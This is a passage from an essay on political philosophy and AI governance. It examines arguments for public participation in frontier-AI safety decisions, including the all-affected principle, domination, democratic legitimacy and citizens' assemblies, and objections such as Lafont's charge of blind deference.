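The first premise is too broad. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will greatly affect all four, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. The obvious explanation is that she is deciding about her own life. A developer that releases a dangerous model is also deciding about other people's lives, so it is enough to claim that people should have a say in decisions that impose a serious risk on them that they cannot avoid.

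That premise applies better to catastrophic risk than to AI in general, since most choices about a chatbot endanger nobody. But it may exclude people who would lose out from caution, such as patients hoping for a drug that the next model might help find. Whether they should have a say depends on whether losing a possible benefit counts as a harm.

We also can't easily tell whom a decision affects before anyone has made it. Releasing a model next week would affect different people than delaying it for a year, and which option wins depends on who gets to choose. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the all-affected principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is practically everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then loses its original purpose of defining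 where one democratic unit should end and another begin.

If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, some decisions may require giving a say to everyone in the world. This is easier to accept for frontier AI than for most subjects, because a pandemic engineered with its help could reach everyone. The main rival principle gives a say to everyone a decision binds, rather than everyone it affects, but it is not clear that this avoids the problem. According to *Who Should Decide*, both principles imply that democracy should become global to some degree.

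People also have unequal stakes in decisions about AI. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to the interests at stake, which would give disabled job applicants more say than other people over hiring software. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* raises the related worry that large public forums, such as those Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, may dilute the concerns of people with the most to lose with the opinions of people with little at stake. For catastrophic risks, people should have a more equal say, since everyone's life is at stake.

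*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) gives a different reason for public participation, which is that society produces the data behind AI and should own and manage it collectively. The paper argues that participation balances technical efficiency and democratic legitimacy better than leaving AI to markets or to states. The point about data may support a claim to a share of the profits, but it is less useful for safety, because people who have never written anything online are just as exposed to an AI-enabled pandemic as those who have written a lot.

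None of this yet favours participation over elections, because voting for a legislator who controls the regulator also gives people an indirect say. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* observes that we already use the principle extensively, if implicitly and unevenly, and defenders of delegation could count elections among those uses.

### Domination without bad results

If a company made every safety decision alone and made them all well, someone who values participation only for its results would have no grounds to object. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, think most arguments for democratising AI have this weakness, because they make democracy optional whenever another arrangement would work better. They instead judge a decision partly by the relationships it creates between people.

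They take their account of justice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that institutions should enable everyone to develop and use their abilities and to express their experience. She used the word "oppression" for institutional constraints on this. Institutions should also enable everyone to take part in determining what they do and the conditions in which they do it, and she used "domination" for institutional constraints on that. People live under domination if others can set the conditions of their action "without reciprocation", meaning that they have no comparable power in return.

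From this Wielinga and Buijsman derive an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust for some people to set the conditions in which others act unless those others have some control in return.
2. Those who build and deploy certain AI systems set such conditions for large numbers of people.
3. Therefore those people should have some control over the builders and deployers, even if the systems work well.

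Their examples are mostly systems already in wide use, such as the algorithms behind search engines and social media feeds. They also mention software that Dutch authorities used to look for fraud and an Austrian system that profiled job-seekers. In Dutch municipalities, they report, civil servants often developed algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Even if the fraud software correctly cleared a benefit claimant, she would have had no part in deciding how it judged her.

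The argument can be extended to catastrophic risk, though less directly. A search engine influences what people do all day, while a model that might help a terrorist doesn't affect what most people do until something goes wrong. Such a model is more like a chemical works. If the owner alone decides how much chlorine to store, the owner decides how much risk the neighbours live with, even if nothing ever leaks. That looks like domination in Young's sense, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that it is somewhat open how much influence over people's actions domination requires.

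The paper also concedes that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate the citizens who elected it, because they would have had an indirect part in the decision. It could still oppress some of them, for example if discriminatory policing reinforced a stereotype, or if nobody gave their perspective due weight. Majority voting alone does not prevent this. The paper therefore calls for representation that is effective, meaning that decision-makers take people's views seriously, and that includes the groups who otherwise have the least power.

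Wielinga and Buijsman argue that having a law doesn't settle the question, because any law like the EU's AI Act leaves open many choices that matter to people. If a law allowed only generative AI that watermarks its output, for example, it would not follow that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with watermarked AI. In their view, further democratic decision-making is needed wherever a law doesn't address something that gives one group dominating influence over another.

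This argument is right about the limits of statutes but proves less than it may seem to. Every law leaves choices open, and a legislature that regulates restaurant kitchens has not wronged anyone by leaving the menu to the chef. The argument has force only where the remaining choice is serious enough that whoever makes it dominates other people. How much catastrophic risk to accept is surely such a choice, and the EU's code of practice leaves developers to propose the level. But legislators could set that level in another law, so "further democratic decision-making" could mean more ordinary legislation.

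A separate argument in the paper is based on experiments in which people judged procedures fairer when they had a voice in them. These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they cannot show by themselves that exclusion is unjust.

### A minimum of democracy

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal of Stockholm University start from legitimacy rather than domination. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, and governance by AI, argue that good results do not make the governance of AI legitimate. It also matters who drew up the list of benefits and risks. Their argument is:

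1. The governance of AI is legitimate only if it reaches a minimum threshold of democracy.
2. To reach it, the people whom decisions affect must have an opportunity to take part in making them as equals, either directly or through bodies whose authority they can trace back to themselves.
3. Nobody authorised the technology companies to make rules for others.
4. Therefore the companies' rules lack legitimacy, however admirable they are.

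They compare the EU's principles for "trustworthy AI" with Microsoft's for "responsible AI". The two lists are so vague and similar that they are hard to tell apart, and Microsoft's may turn out to matter more. But a "chain of legitimacy" connects the EU's rules with its citizens, while no such chain leads to Microsoft. Like Strøm's chain of delegation, the EU's chain runs from voters through parliaments to the agencies that parliaments mandate.

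Erman and Furendal count voting for a parliament as an opportunity to participate, and they consider the AI Act legitimate although the unelected European Commission proposed it. On that reading, a well-run system of delegation can meet their minimum. They might be stricter about an agency that chose its own risk threshold, since they describe mandated bodies as making non-coercive administrative decisions, and an order to withdraw a model is coercive. Parliament itself might then have to approve the threshold.

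In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) openly assume, rather than prove, that AI governance is global in scope and that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. From these assumptions, they conclude that much of existing global AI governance falls short of that minimum. Someone who thinks that competence alone confers authority will reject the second assumption and therefore the conclusion.

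Erman and Furendal do offer a reason to accept it. The developers of a chatbot called Politician Sam claimed that it could read voters' views from social media and provide "true representation". Erman and Furendal think that even if the chatbot made better policy than any parliament, it could not be the ultimate source of political authority, because democracy is an ideal of self-determination as well as a method for reaching good decisions. This is persuasive, because people whose preferences a machine collects and satisfies are still being governed without taking part in governing.

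Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish "democratic agents", who have authority to decide on behalf of others, from "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. A company that is sincere about those values can be an agent of democracy, but that doesn't make it a democratic agent, because it represents only itself.

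Outside bodies have better prospects of getting a public mandate. The Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law, and Erman and Furendal think that organisations with moral authority, and possibly those with expert authority, might one day get similar mandates for AI. If a statute appointed METR to its position inside Anthropic, its staff would act on behalf of the public rather than by agreement with the company, even if their work stayed exactly the same.

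### Who defines safety

Someone must decide what a threshold is for before anyone can set it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised this problem in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it, could limit the dangers.

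*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes an article on the harms of unrestrained digital technologies. According to the quoted passage, years of research show that people use advanced versions of these technologies to gain power and money, and that human rights, social justice and democracy suffer. The article therefore counts protecting those values as part of making AI safe. One could then argue that what counts as safe depends on which values one wants to protect, and that the public should share in that choice because technical researchers have no special authority over it.

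Some people who worry about extinction reject the broad definition of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for well over a decade, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, also preferred to name each concern precisely. Albergotti agreed, noting that America's workplace safety agency is not also responsible for retraining laid-off workers or cutting carbon emissions. He feared that a broad label would draw work on bioweapons into political fights over diversity.

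Nelson answered that the broad meaning came first. She said that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always worked on many kinds of harm, and that Britain's institute had narrowed the field to technical issues with future systems.

Yudkowsky is probably right that different problems need different specialists. But even if the problems have separate names, somebody still has to decide how to divide money and attention between them. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers made that choice, and voters can remove them. Anyone who thinks they chose badly needs a further argument to show that the choice lacked democratic legitimacy.

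A sociotechnical approach does not by itself establish that the public must share in the decisions. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises Lazar and Nelson as stressing the values of diverse stakeholders, but it also recommends work calling for more expertise from the humanities and social sciences. Consulting those experts would not require public participation. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, a later workshop that Lazar helped to organise noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, but left their precise role open.

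### Public buy-in as a condition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on development that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement appeared on 22 October 2025, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day that the signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon.

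The two conditions are separate, so even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would remain until the public accepted it too. Under the statement, the experts' assurance of safety is not enough, and the burden is on those who want to go ahead. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the statement, wants the public to have "a much stronger say" in such decisions, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

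But requiring buy-in gives the public only something like a veto over superintelligence, because other people still design the system and choose when to ask. The statement also does not define the public or specify how to measure its support. Congress might claim that a vote to lift the ban showed buy-in, and a company might claim the same of a favourable opinion poll. If buy-in means a fair vote after an open debate, it comes much closer to democratic legitimacy than if it means only approval, a form of perceived legitimacy that clever marketing could produce.

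In the institute's own national poll, Hardin reports, 64 per cent of Americans surveyed said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because people who did not endorse the status quo may have been undecided or have wanted only modest rules. A substantial majority still favoured caution, but answering a poll gives people no control over what happens next.

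### Why voting might not be enough

Someone could accept any of these arguments and still think that elections give people enough of a say. Advocates of public participation must also argue that voting and representation do not give people the say they should have over AI safety. They point to unelected developers, effects that cross borders, and choices that are hard to reverse.

AI developers are unelected. So are the makers of aircraft and medicines, and we deal with that by having public agencies license their products. The natural remedy for unelected power is a law, as Erman and Furendal's approval of the AI Act suggests.

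Advocates of participation can answer that developers also influence the legislators who are meant to control them. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI lobbied over the AI Act and that Sam Altman met American lawmakers and European leaders in private. They also describe a narrative in which AI is too complex, and politics too cumbersome, for elected officials to regulate on their own. If legislators believe this, the formal chain of delegation may remain intact while the companies make many of the decisions. That is a serious reason to doubt that elections are working well here. It could justify public participation, but also, equally, limits on lobbying and better technical staff for legislators, which would be easier to introduce.

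A harder problem for elections is that AI's risks cross national borders. A nurse in Nairobi can't vote for the US Congress, which regulates OpenAI and Anthropic, even though a catastrophe that began in California could kill her. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reason that AI affects everyone and so should arguably be under democratic control. But they trace the legitimacy of the EU's AI Act only to EU citizens, while noting the hope that it will set the standard for the rest of the world, whose people had no part in it.

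Defenders of delegation can point to treaties, through which governments act for their own peoples. Treaties extend the chain of delegation, but citizens find it hard to follow or influence such distant institutions, and some of the governments are not democratic. China signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration on AI safety, for example, but its people did not choose their government in free elections. Defenders can also reply that national decisions often affect people in other countries. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it can hurt borrowers in Argentina, and hardly anyone says that Argentines should help to set the rate. But the comparison is weaker for catastrophic AI risks, which could kill everyone.

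Even so, the nurse in Nairobi gains nothing from a panel of Americans. Cross-border effects are a reason for transnational participation or stronger treaties. They are about as strong an objection to national participation as they are to national elections.

One argument for public participation is that some decisions about AI cannot be reversed. Elections control governments largely by letting voters remove people who made bad decisions. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and others have copied them, a new government cannot undo the release. If people can influence such a decision effectively only before it is made, they need a way to do so.

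The Manhattan Project shows that an elected leader's approval can give the public little control over a catastrophic risk. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, the project's physicists considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the odds of destroying the Earth had been worse than about three in a million, according to the novelist Pearl Buck, who later interviewed him. An elected president had authorised the project, but few members of Congress knew what it was, so voters could not have objected to Compton's threshold.

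Wartime secrecy would have ruled out a citizens' panel too, so the example is stronger evidence against secrecy than against representation. Elected governments also take irreversible decisions openly, such as flooding a valley for a dam, and they can require a supermajority or a second vote when the stakes are high. A referendum would go further, and it would count as public participation because voters would make the decision themselves. Irreversibility is a reason to seek consent in advance on the particular question, which an ordinary general election rarely provides.

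Public participation does not help people not yet born, who may have the most at stake but cannot vote, join a panel or answer a poll. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that at some point the model of democracy as a way of adding up interests must give way to an epistemic one, which values democracy as a way of finding the right answer. On the epistemic model, the case for adding public participation depends on whether it improves decisions, which might vary from one decision to the next.

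### The work of taking part

Participation also takes work, and the people whose knowledge is most useful often have the least time and money to give. Wielinga and Buijsman worry about epistemic exploitation, in which one group uses another's knowledge and effort without a fair return. They mention universities that expect Black staff to do extra work explaining diversity, which benefits the university but not the staff.

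The same could happen in AI safety. A developer that wants to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous dieting advice could learn a lot from people who have had eating disorders. They would spend hours describing painful experiences, and the developer would get a safer product that is also easier to sell.

Drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, Wielinga and Buijsman describe other ways inclusion can go wrong. A committee may invite people and then dismiss them for not meeting its own standards of competence. It may also demand proof they cannot give, for example by requiring people of colour who describe everyday slights to show that none of them was a misunderstanding.

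Their remedies include paying participants, recording what they say so that anyone can check what came of it, and letting them choose which issues to discuss. They also suggest concentrating on governance rather than design, because helping to design a system takes a lot of work that mostly benefits its owner, while helping to govern it gives participants some control. They think it is unfair to ask people to participate when their participation could not have any effect.

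These rules seem sensible, and the preference for governance suits AI safety well, because people can help decide how much risk to accept without reliving an illness for a company's benefit. Payment solves less, because it compensates people for their time but still lets the developer ignore their advice.

Some people may not be free to refuse an invitation to participate. Benefit claimants invited by the agency that decides their payments may wonder what happens if they say no, and people who decline may fear that a system will harm others like them because nobody spoke up. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that this worry may never go away entirely.

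Pohlhaus compares the constant demand for such help to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. The comparison partly supports delegation. Wheelchair users may reasonably prefer to leave the design to a competent architect, as long as they can get a ramp corrected if it is too steep.

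## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative proposals for AI

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people who deliberate on the public's behalf. Organisers choose the members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it over several sessions and issue a joint report. Political scientists call any such group a "mini-public", including smaller ones that meet for a day or two. By November 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies on subjects from abortion to urban planning, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

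### Legitimacy as justification

The case for citizens' assemblies usually starts from the deliberative view of democracy, which holds that a decision is legitimate if those who make it can justify it, after fair discussion, to the people it binds. In a well-known version of this view, Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) tests decisions by whether free and equal people could agree to them through reasoning. Jürgen Habermas wanted decisions to be settled by the better argument rather than by threats or bargaining power.

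Suppose a regulator allows models that carry a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A developer would like that rule because its investors expect a return, but that gives a nurse who bears the risk no reason to accept it. She can weigh the argument that these models will probably speed up cancer research and that she would benefit too, even if she rejects it.

Polls cannot replace deliberation. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what people think of different proposals. Most people who answer a poll question about superintelligence have never had to defend their answer to someone who disagrees, and some would change their minds if they did.

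If legitimacy depends only on what people *could* agree to, a thoughtful official might work that out alone, and nobody else would need to take part. Deliberative democrats can answer that officials are bad at guessing other people's objections, which makes discussion useful but not essential. Or they can answer that we owe people a real chance to reply to the reasons we give them, which does make some kind of public discussion a requirement.

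Neither answer shows that the discussion must happen in an assembly, since parliaments discuss things too. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argued in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour unusual people, such as the wealthy and the confident, and that a lottery opens power to everyone on equal terms. She had argued earlier, in *Democratic Reason* (2012), that a diverse group can outperform a smaller group of experts because its members approach a problem in different ways. Jonathan Benson replied in 2021 that diversity helps less as problems get larger and more complex. That is a reason for caution in applying her argument to AI, although deciding how much risk to accept is probably less technical than estimating it.

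### How an assembly works

An assembly begins with a mandate, in which an authority sets the question and states what it will do with the answer. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider several topics, including the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

The question put to a citizens' assembly affects both what its members can say and how useful their answer is. If a government asks what AI should be for, the members can say whatever they like, but ministers can pick what suits them from a vague report. If it asks whether a waiting period for new models should last 60 or 90 days, it will get a usable answer, but the members will have had no chance to reject waiting periods or ask for a ban. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests asking assemblies to state how much risk a society will bear, to set limits in advance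 on what officials may do in an emergency, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It would leave specialists to diagnose technical incidents.

Organisers then choose the members by lottery. Suppose a government wants 100 people to consider how much danger a frontier model may pose. It sends invitations to 10,000 random addresses, and 5 per cent of the recipients accept. A second lottery then picks 100 people from these 500 volunteers. Climate Assembly UK, which reported in 2020, had a similar response rate. It sent 30,000 invitations, received 1,748 acceptances and chose 110 people.

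Even if everyone invited accepted, chance alone could produce an unrepresentative group. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 9.8 percentage points for 100 people. If exactly half of the country favoured a pause in AI development, a random assembly of that size could plausibly start with 41 supporters or with 59. A final vote of 55 to 45 would therefore be weak evidence of how the whole country would vote after the same discussion, though a vote of 85 to 15 would be strong evidence. A random assembly of 100 would also have a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

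Volunteering adds a bias that a larger assembly would not remove. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people invited are very worried about AI, and 300 of them accept but only 200 of the other 7,000 do, very worried people make up 60 per cent of the volunteers but 30 per cent of the population. An assembly of all 500 volunteers would be just as lopsided as an assembly of 100.

Organisers correct for some of this by setting quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and drawing a panel that meets them. Those quotas would not help much in the example if worried people of every age and region were keener to attend. Climate Assembly UK also balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change, and an assembly on AI could do the same for concern about AI. But organisers can balance only the characteristics they measure, and people who give up several weekends for a public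 body may trust government more than neighbours who share their age, education and opinions.

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If 20 young men volunteer for 10 places and 150 pensioners volunteer for 20, each young man has a one in two chance and each pensioner has a less than one in seven chance. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* in 2021 that makes these chances as equal as the quotas allow.

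A bias of 30 points is a serious problem if the assembly's vote is supposed to stand in for everyone's. Such errors matter less if its job is to find good arguments and workable compromises, because that requires a wide range of people more than an exactly representative sample.

The members then hear evidence. Organisers, often with an advisory group, choose the witnesses, and on frontier AI they would have as much trouble as a minister in finding experts who are independent of the developers. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people who would serve for two years and select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules for AI models to follow. The members would first spend three months, far longer than most assemblies have, learning about AI with materials compiled by experts in government and industry. This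 would give industry influence over the members before they have discussed anything, so critics of the industry should at least choose some of the reading.

The members then talk, usually at small tables where a facilitator keeps anyone from dominating. In 2024, Taiwan's government held an assembly on fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what people should do together. According to Tang's page *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, thousands volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 people to mirror the population. They met online in 44 rooms of about ten people each.

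An AI system at each table showed transcripts, summarised, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. To send an idea forward, a member had to persuade the rest of the table that they could live with it. Tang says the most drastic proposals therefore never got past the tables. This rule is a sensible way to find a policy on scam advertisements that most people will tolerate. It could be a drawback for AI safety, because ten people who disagree about a ban on superintelligence may settle on labelling, while some informed people think a drastic measure such as a ban is the right one.

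Finally, the members vote on recommendations, and the authority replies. Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion, a parliamentary committee considered the report, and about two-thirds of voters agreed to repeal the ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 straight away, and the government later weakened many others. One way to narrow the gap between recommendations and law is for members to help write the legal text. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Claudia Chwalisz examines how the permanent Paris assembly does this.

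If officials may ignore an assembly's report, the assembly is what Arnstein, in her ladder of citizen participation, called placation, however well it worked. Officials who must reply publicly with reasons still make the decision, but they would find it more embarrassing to ignore the report.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for assemblies on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Landemore still thinks the ideal would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she worried that there might not be time for this and proposed three tiers that run at different speeds.

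The first tier is a consultation that AI models would conduct and summarise. A chatbot would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do, and who should govern it. Landemore thinks this could produce a short draft constitution for AI within months, with results broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct or replace what the models had written. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

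The world would have at least a first draft if powerful AI arrives soon, and better-made drafts would replace that one if it takes longer. Landemore wants to start with the companies because of their reach. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Meta reported a billion monthly users of its assistant. She also cites the companies' earlier public-input exercises as evidence that they could do it.

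Even a billion users would not represent all of humanity. People who cannot or will not use AI would have no voice in the first tier, and they may have the strongest objections. A larger sample does not correct this kind of bias. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a mock ballot and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose, but he won 46 of the 48 states.

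Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them without declaring them void. Women in many countries, however, waited more than a century for the vote. The comparison shows that a document can gain legitimacy after a bad start, which is strong support for building the slower tiers but little support for relying on the first tier alone.

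The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects that refusing to take part would be damaging, because a country or company could lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and chip supplies. But somebody would have to impose these penalties, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so it is hard to see who would cut off the United States. Landemore admits that her plan is not guaranteed to work and that countries violate the Universal Declaration daily.

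### An assembly as a witness

A month later, Landemore proposed a quite different role for assemblies in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). The paper begins with the September calls to slow down. Several chief executives agreed that the industry should pace itself, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because the competition between labs sits inside a competition between governments, and both labs and governments fear losing to their rivals. "If we slow down, China wins" is therefore the main argument against binding rules on American labs.

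Landemore and Tang think that such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think of it. In the stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take it. Here the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country gets by continuing to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

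Some made-up numbers show the difference. The table gives the payoff to one country, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A country that trusts its rival enough will slow down voluntarily, and better evidence about what the rival is doing can create that trust.

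Trust is harder with more players. Suppose five labs face these payoffs and a slowdown works only if all five join. If a lab is 90 per cent sure that each of the other four will hold back, and their choices are independent, it should put the chance that all four hold back at 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent, which is just too low.

If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing ahead alone would beat a shared slowdown. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* however much the country trusts its rival. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would not help. The proposal therefore depends on whether governments value a shared slowdown more than a lead. Landemore and Tang think they should, because a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included".

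Governments may disagree. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". The Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". According to the episode's summary, the analyst Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

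We can't tell from these reactions which game the two governments are playing, because distrustful players in a stag hunt behave just like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's position fits the stag hunt fairly well. According to Eunews, he thinks that labs in democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. But if Trump really believes that the danger is exaggerated, he has little reason to want both countries to slow down.

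Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Outside evaluators could provide some of the verification, but the labs engage them and set the thresholds they apply, so rival labs, and especially rival governments, have little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

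A lottery prevents anyone from bribing or threatening members of an assembly before they are picked, but not afterwards. A member from Shanghai would go home to live under the Chinese government, and a member from Texas might work for a supplier of Nvidia. Ordinary people also cannot check a model themselves, so the assembly would depend on evaluators for the facts. If the Chinese government distrusts the evaluators, it may not trust an assembly that relies on them.

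Arms control has usually solved this problem differently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, so each side relied on its own people. An international inspectorate with its own technical staff could also be a credible witness. An assembly seems better suited to setting the standard that inspectors apply, because neither government would accept a threshold written by the other. Setting the standard would also give the public a say in how much risk to accept. An assembly that served only as a witness could make other people's promises believable without giving the public that say.

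### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly, and as a guarantee that the companies would not end up owning a process they had started. The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the dialogue began in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and that the UN convened all 193 member states for it.

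The members of this forum are governments, and a campaign called the Citizens' Track wants to bring the public into it. Its website, Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, gives its goal as "embedding community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the heart of international AI governance". Connected by Data, which works on giving communities a say over data and AI, is the interim secretariat. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and at the end of July it published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

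A community assembly that anyone can organise is cheaper than a national one and can include people from places where a national lottery would select very few. But it has a weaker claim to represent a population, especially if a local group recruits people it already knows. A larger problem is that the Global Dialogue has no authority over developers. Even if governments adopted the Citizens' Track in full, the public would only be joining a discussion, and decisions about models would still be made in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing. The campaign may still be worthwhile, because if the UN ever acquires real powers over AI, it will be easier to continue consulting citizens than to start.

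A global assembly is at least possible to organise. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a permanent one being set up with climate as its first subject. The organisers of an earlier climate assembly, in 2021, picked 100 places by a population-weighted lottery and had local organisations recruit candidates there. An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. Treating people equally requires these proportions, but an American president would probably not take instructions from such an assembly.

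### Blind deference

The most influential objection to giving assemblies power comes from Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she accepts the deliberative view and argues that handing decisions to mini-publics betrays it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people should not have to obey decisions that they cannot endorse for reasons of their own.
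2. Members of a mini-public often change their minds because they have heard evidence and arguments that nobody else has heard.
3. Everyone outside would therefore have to obey conclusions that they may disagree with, simply because the members reached them.
4. That is blind deference, so mini-publics should not make binding decisions for everyone else.

Telling people that the members of a citizens' assembly were just like them does no good, because the better an assembly works, the more its members' opinions differ from those of the population they came from. People outside the assembly also have less control over its members than over politicians. Voters can choose a candidate who shares their views and vote against that candidate next time, but they can neither choose nor remove members picked by lottery.

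Defenders of citizens' assemblies can answer the objection that other citizens would have to defer to them by leaving the final decision with voters. This is how Ireland used its assembly's recommendations. In Oregon, small panels of citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings that the state sends to every voter, who can read the reasons and ignore them. Lafont favours uses like these, in which mini-publics prompt a wider debate. Defenders could also reply that we already defer to juries, but this comparison is weaker because a jury applies existing law to one defendant, while an assembly on AI risk would help to make the rule for everybody.

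Tang seems to agree that a lottery is not enough. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba that assemblies should be one of three methods used at the same time.

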